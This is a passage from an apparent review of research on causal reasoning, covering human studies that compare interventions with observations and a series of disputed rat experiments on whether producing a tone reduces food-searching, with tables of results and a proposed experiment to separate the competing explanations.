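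The two groups gave similar answers about observations, but their answers about raising sonin differed by five animals. Only the graph can explain this difference, since the records were identical. If the students had simply carried over the associations they had seen, the two groups' answers would have matched. They also could not have learned the answers by trial and error, because they had never seen an intervention.

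The mistakes in the common-cause column also form a pattern. If pixin is the common cause, changing sonin has no effect on xanthan, so the answers for raising and lowering sonin should be equal. But the students expected less xanthan after someone lowered sonin. The same mistake appeared in most of the other experiments.

The first experiment used 50 students and five substances, with causes that always produced their effects. The correct answer to the main intervention question was 10 animals out of 20, and the average answer was 8.5. Because a person who has no idea might also guess half, the third experiment varied how common the cause was. Its 32 students read about a bacterium that gives dogs both gastric problems and antibodies, and that had infected either 16 or 4 of the 20 dogs in the records. If someone gives healthy dogs a substance that upsets their stomachs, the upset is not evidence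 of infection, so the correct prediction is antibodies in 15 dogs when the bacterium is common and in 5 when it is rare. The students' average answers were 13.3 and 8.3, so they had evidently used the records, though not fully.

The fourth experiment, with another 32 students, varied how strongly the bacterium caused each effect. When the students imagined someone causing gastric problems, they predicted antibodies in 8.6 dogs if the bacterium usually produced antibodies and in 7.3 if it often failed to. The correct answers were 10 and 5. The evidence that people consider a cause's strength when they predict the results of interventions is therefore weaker than the evidence that they consider how common the cause is.

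Comparing two gaps in predictions measures the remaining error. The first is the gap between predictions for animals observed to have an effect and predictions for animals observed to lack it. The second is the same gap when someone has produced or removed the effect. With a common cause, the second gap should be zero.

| Common-cause condition | Gap after observing | Gap after intervening |
|---|---|---|
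| Experiment 1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Experiment 2 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Experiment 3, common bacterium | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Experiment 3, rare bacterium | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Experiment 4, antibodies a weak effect | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Experiment 4, antibodies a strong effect | 9.5 | 0.0 |

In every condition but the last, the second gap is between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter of the first. These averages would arise if about a quarter of the students treated interventions as observations and the rest answered correctly, or if every student made a small error in that direction. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some students confused interventions with observations. They also think people find it hard to imagine lowering something that is already normal. A few students in the first experiment believed that this would push other substances below normal as well.

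These students were shown the causal graph, but working one out from data is harder. Waldmann and Hagmayer report that when Steyvers and colleagues (2003) gave people this task, participants did somewhat better if they could intervene, though still far from perfectly. Lagnado and Sloman (2004) found a similar advantage for people learning about a causal chain, but their participants' judgments of how likely one event made another did not fully follow the correct model.

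### Rats that produce a tone

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal reasoning in rats*, argued that rats can also tell the difference. The later chapter by Blaisdell and Waldmann, in *Rational Rats*, describes the method in detail. Hungry rats saw a flashing light for ten seconds. Sometimes a ten-second tone followed, and at other times the rats got sugar water for ten seconds. The researchers hoped to teach the rats this graph:

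tone ← light → food

For the test, the researchers put a lever the rats had never seen into the chamber and turned off the light and the food supply. For some of the rats, pressing the lever sounded the tone. For each of the others, the lever did nothing, and the tone sounded whenever a partner in another chamber pressed its lever. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the food niche during the tone.

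If the light causes both the tone and the food, hearing the tone is evidence that the light has come on, and so that food is coming. When the rat produces the tone itself with a lever, the tone is not evidence that the light has come on, so P(food | do(tone)) = P(food). Rats that only heard the tone searched for food, and rats that produced it searched less.

Pressing a lever might reduce searching for many reasons, including distraction. But a distraction should have reduced it after every kind of training, and two controls showed no such reduction. During training, the rats also heard a clicking sound that always came on together with sugar water. If the clicks cause food, it makes no difference who or what causes the clicks, and these rats searched equally often whether or not they had produced them. In a second experiment, some rats learned that the tone came before the light and the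 light before food. Pressing the lever for the tone did not reduce their searching either.

In 2008, Leising, Wong and colleagues from the same laboratory replaced the lever press with an unfamiliar clicking sound just before the tone. The click did not reduce searching, so not every event before the tone has the same effect as a press. They also tested rats on two days, once with a working lever and once without, and the rats' searching matched the condition on each day. Finally, they pooled the first test trials of several experiments and found that rats searched less even the first time they produced the tone. Gradual learning about the lever does not easily explain this, since learning to associate a sound with food usually takes dozens of trials.

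Blaisdell and Waldmann use causal models to predict how rats behave. They leave open what mechanism produces the behaviour and do not conclude that rats consciously think about causes.

### Did the rats learn the intended graph?

The training was an odd way to teach a common cause, because the effects of a common cause normally occur together and the tone and the food never did. Taken literally, the training showed that a tone meant no food. Blaisdell and Waldmann reply that rats often connect two events that have each been paired with a third, at least when there are few trials, and that their rats did search for food when they heard the tone.

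A second difficulty is that the rats could see that the light was off. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, point out that if only the light connects the tone with food, a rat that can see the light is off should not expect food when it hears the tone, whoever produced the tone. They propose that the rats may instead have inferred some unseen cause of the light, the tone and the food.

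Another possibility is that the rats did not know whether the light was on. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, describe a pilot study from Blaisdell's laboratory in which the tone had come before the light in training. The rats did not search when they heard the tone, but they did in later experiments, when the researchers removed the bulb before the test. Blaisdell and colleagues suggested in 2009 that rats distinguish between a light that is off and a light they cannot check. Dwyer and Burgess reply that standard theories of association predict the same results in related experiments if rats can learn about the unlit bulb itself.

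### Was the lever in the way?

A rat that is busy with a lever has less time to look for food. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, call this *response competition*. They repeated both original experiments and recorded lever presses as well as visits to the food niche. In the conditions where rats pressed more during the tone or the clicks, they searched less for food.

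Dwyer and colleagues also failed to reproduce the contrast between common-cause training and the controls. In their version of the first experiment, producing the tone made little difference to searching but producing the clicks reduced it, which is the reverse of the original result.

Blaisdell and Waldmann replied that if pressing took time away from searching, the rats that pressed most should have searched least. They found no such correlation within the groups, either in their own data or in those of Dwyer and colleagues. But Dwyer and Burgess argue that the test should be whether searching falls in the conditions where pressing rises, because within a group, a more active rat may do more of everything, which would hide any competition between the two behaviors.

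This argument defends response competition as an explanation of Dwyer and Burgess's own data, but it does not explain why producing the clicks left searching unchanged in the original experiment, where the lever was just as much in the way. Dwyer and Burgess grant that no experiment had directly tested whether competition could produce that contrast, and that competition is compatible with reasoning. Someone who turns on a sprinkler at the front of the house cannot take in the washing at the back at the same time, but may still understand that wet windows are no longer a sign of rain. Their case rests on Morgan's Canon, an 1894 rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain its behaviour.

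It isn't always clear which explanation is simpler. Kutlu and Schmajuk reproduced the original results with a computer model of associative learning. According to Bowers and Timberlake, the lever press in this model comes to signal that food is not coming. The model contains nothing like reasoning, but it combines so many mechanisms that researchers have to run it to find out what it predicts. Dwyer and Burgess themselves ask whether many low-level processes are simpler than a few high-level ones.

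### Taking the lever away

Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, tried to reduce the competition. The first of their three experiments, which Burgess (2012) reports in full in *Associative analyses of reasoning-like behaviour in rats*, used 32 rats and two sounds, A and B. Half the rats learned that A came before B and, separately, before food. The other half learned that B came before A and that A came before food. When a rat pressed the lever in the test, B began to sound and the lever immediately disappeared, so the rat could not go on pressing.

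Rats still searched less during B if they had produced it. There was no longer a lever to press, so continued pressing cannot fully explain the reduction. But the reduction was about the same after both kinds of training, whereas the causal account predicts a reduction only when A is a common cause.

The experiment also tested an idea from Leising and colleagues that an outside event might work like a lever press if rats first learned that it caused the sound. Burgess and colleagues taught all the rats that a light came before B. The rats should then attribute B to the light, which would make B weaker evidence of A and therefore of food. In the test, the light did not clearly reduce searching, and the slight reduction was, if anything, larger in the group where the theory predicts no reduction.

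The other two experiments also went against the causal account. In one, rats that had already learned that the lever produced B should have been more likely to attribute B to their own press, but pressing no longer affected how much they searched. In the last experiment, rats with common-cause training searched *more* during B when it followed a signal that had predicted it than when it followed another signal.

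| Experiment | Effect of pressing after common-cause training | Effect of pressing after control training |
|---|---|---|
| Blaisdell and colleagues, both experiments | Less searching | No clear difference |
| Leising and colleagues, two-day test | Less searching | No clear difference |
| Dwyer and colleagues, first experiment | No clear difference | Less searching |
| Burgess and colleagues, first experiment | Less searching | Less searching |
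| Bowers and Timberlake | Less searching | Not tested |

In four of the five rows, rats search less after producing the sound. The case for causal reasoning depends on the contrast with control training, which only Blaisdell's laboratory has found. In *Neural Investigations into Causal Interventions and Reasoning in Rats*, a dissertation supervised by Blaisdell, Wong (2013) reports that the effect vanished after the researchers made the sounds louder, and that the new data looked like those of Dwyer and colleagues. Wong suspected that the louder sounds startled the rats. Lowering the volume from 20 to 8 decibels above the background noise appeared to bring the effect back.

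Wong then predicted that the effect would disappear in rats that pressed the lever out of habit, and in rats with damage to a brain region needed for learning what their actions achieve. The data supported neither prediction.

### What rats do before they press

Bowers and Timberlake suspected that both sides had started measuring too late. They trained 20 rats on the common-cause task and continuously recorded each rat's location, including in the seconds before the tone. During the tone, the rats that had produced it spent less time at the food trough than their partners, as in the original study. But just before the tone, they had spent more time there than their partners. The two differences were almost the same size, 13.1 units on the researchers' scale during the tone and 12.4 before it.

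On their account, hungry rats grab and bite small objects that stick out, such as the lever, much as they would seize a cricket. They first explore, then investigate places where food might be, then grab. A rat that has just pressed the lever has moved on from investigating to grabbing. Its partner hears the tone at an arbitrary point in its own sequence, so the two behave differently even if they expect food equally.

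The strongest evidence for this comes from the partners. Their levers did nothing, but these rats also searched more before they happened to touch the lever and less just afterwards, even though they had no tone to explain away. Rats that produced the tone also handled the lever more while the tone sounded and moved around the chamber at least as much as their partners, which would be surprising if they had merely stopped expecting food. Response competition also fitted the data poorly. In one version, the best fit required that touching the lever delay a rat's search by 14 seconds, although the trough was a few centimetres away. The model of feeding sequences fitted much better, even after a penalty for its extra adjustable parameters.

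Giving both rats the tone at the same time means they hear it equally often, but the press still isn't independent of everything else that affects searching. The rat's motivation influences both pressing and searching, so by Woodward's conditions the press is a poor intervention for studying how the tone affects searching. The same problem arises with the farmer who shoots mainly sick-looking rats. A lever that sounded the tone after a random delay would help to separate the tone's effect from that of motivation.

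However, Bowers and Timberlake did not include the control training, so their experiment cannot explain why the controls came out differently in Blaisdell's laboratory. They argue that those controls are weak evidence anyway, because failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none, and because the kinds of training also differed in timing and in how directly they linked the sound to food. In a second paper, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) make a similar complaint about the unfamiliar clicks that Leising and colleagues used, because there was little reason to expect rats to treat a new sound as a cause without any training. They still think rats may reason about causes, and reject only the claim that this task has shown it.

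### An experiment that could separate the accounts

In all of these studies, a rat that reasons correctly and a rat that is just occupied with pressing the lever both search less for food. Wong describes an unpublished experiment, run with Blaisdell, in which the two kinds of rat should behave differently. Food arrived at unpredictable times, so the rats searched for it constantly. They then learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, before a series of mild electric shocks. Rats that expect a shock freeze and stop searching. A rat that hears the tone without having produced it should search less, while a rat that knows it produced the tone has no reason to expect a shock and should keep searching. If pressing the lever interferes with searching, the rats that press it should search less than the others.

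The rats that pressed the lever searched more, which counts against response competition. But a rat pressing a lever is not frozen with fear, while its partner may be at that moment. The pressing rats could therefore have searched more because they pressed when they were less afraid, whatever they believed about the tone.

Control training would help here too. Suppose that other rats learn that the tone comes before the light and the light before the shock. Producing the tone should then be as frightening as hearing it. Each account makes a different prediction about how much the rats that press will search, compared with their partners:

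| Account | Tone ← light → shock | Tone → light → shock |
|---|---|---|
| Rats reason about causes | More | The same |
| The lever gets in the way | Less | Less |
| Rats press when they are less afraid | More | More |

Deriving predictions from Kutlu and Schmajuk's associative model would require a new simulation. The pattern in the first row would be convincing only if more than one laboratory found it, with enough rats to distinguish "the same" from a failure to detect a difference.
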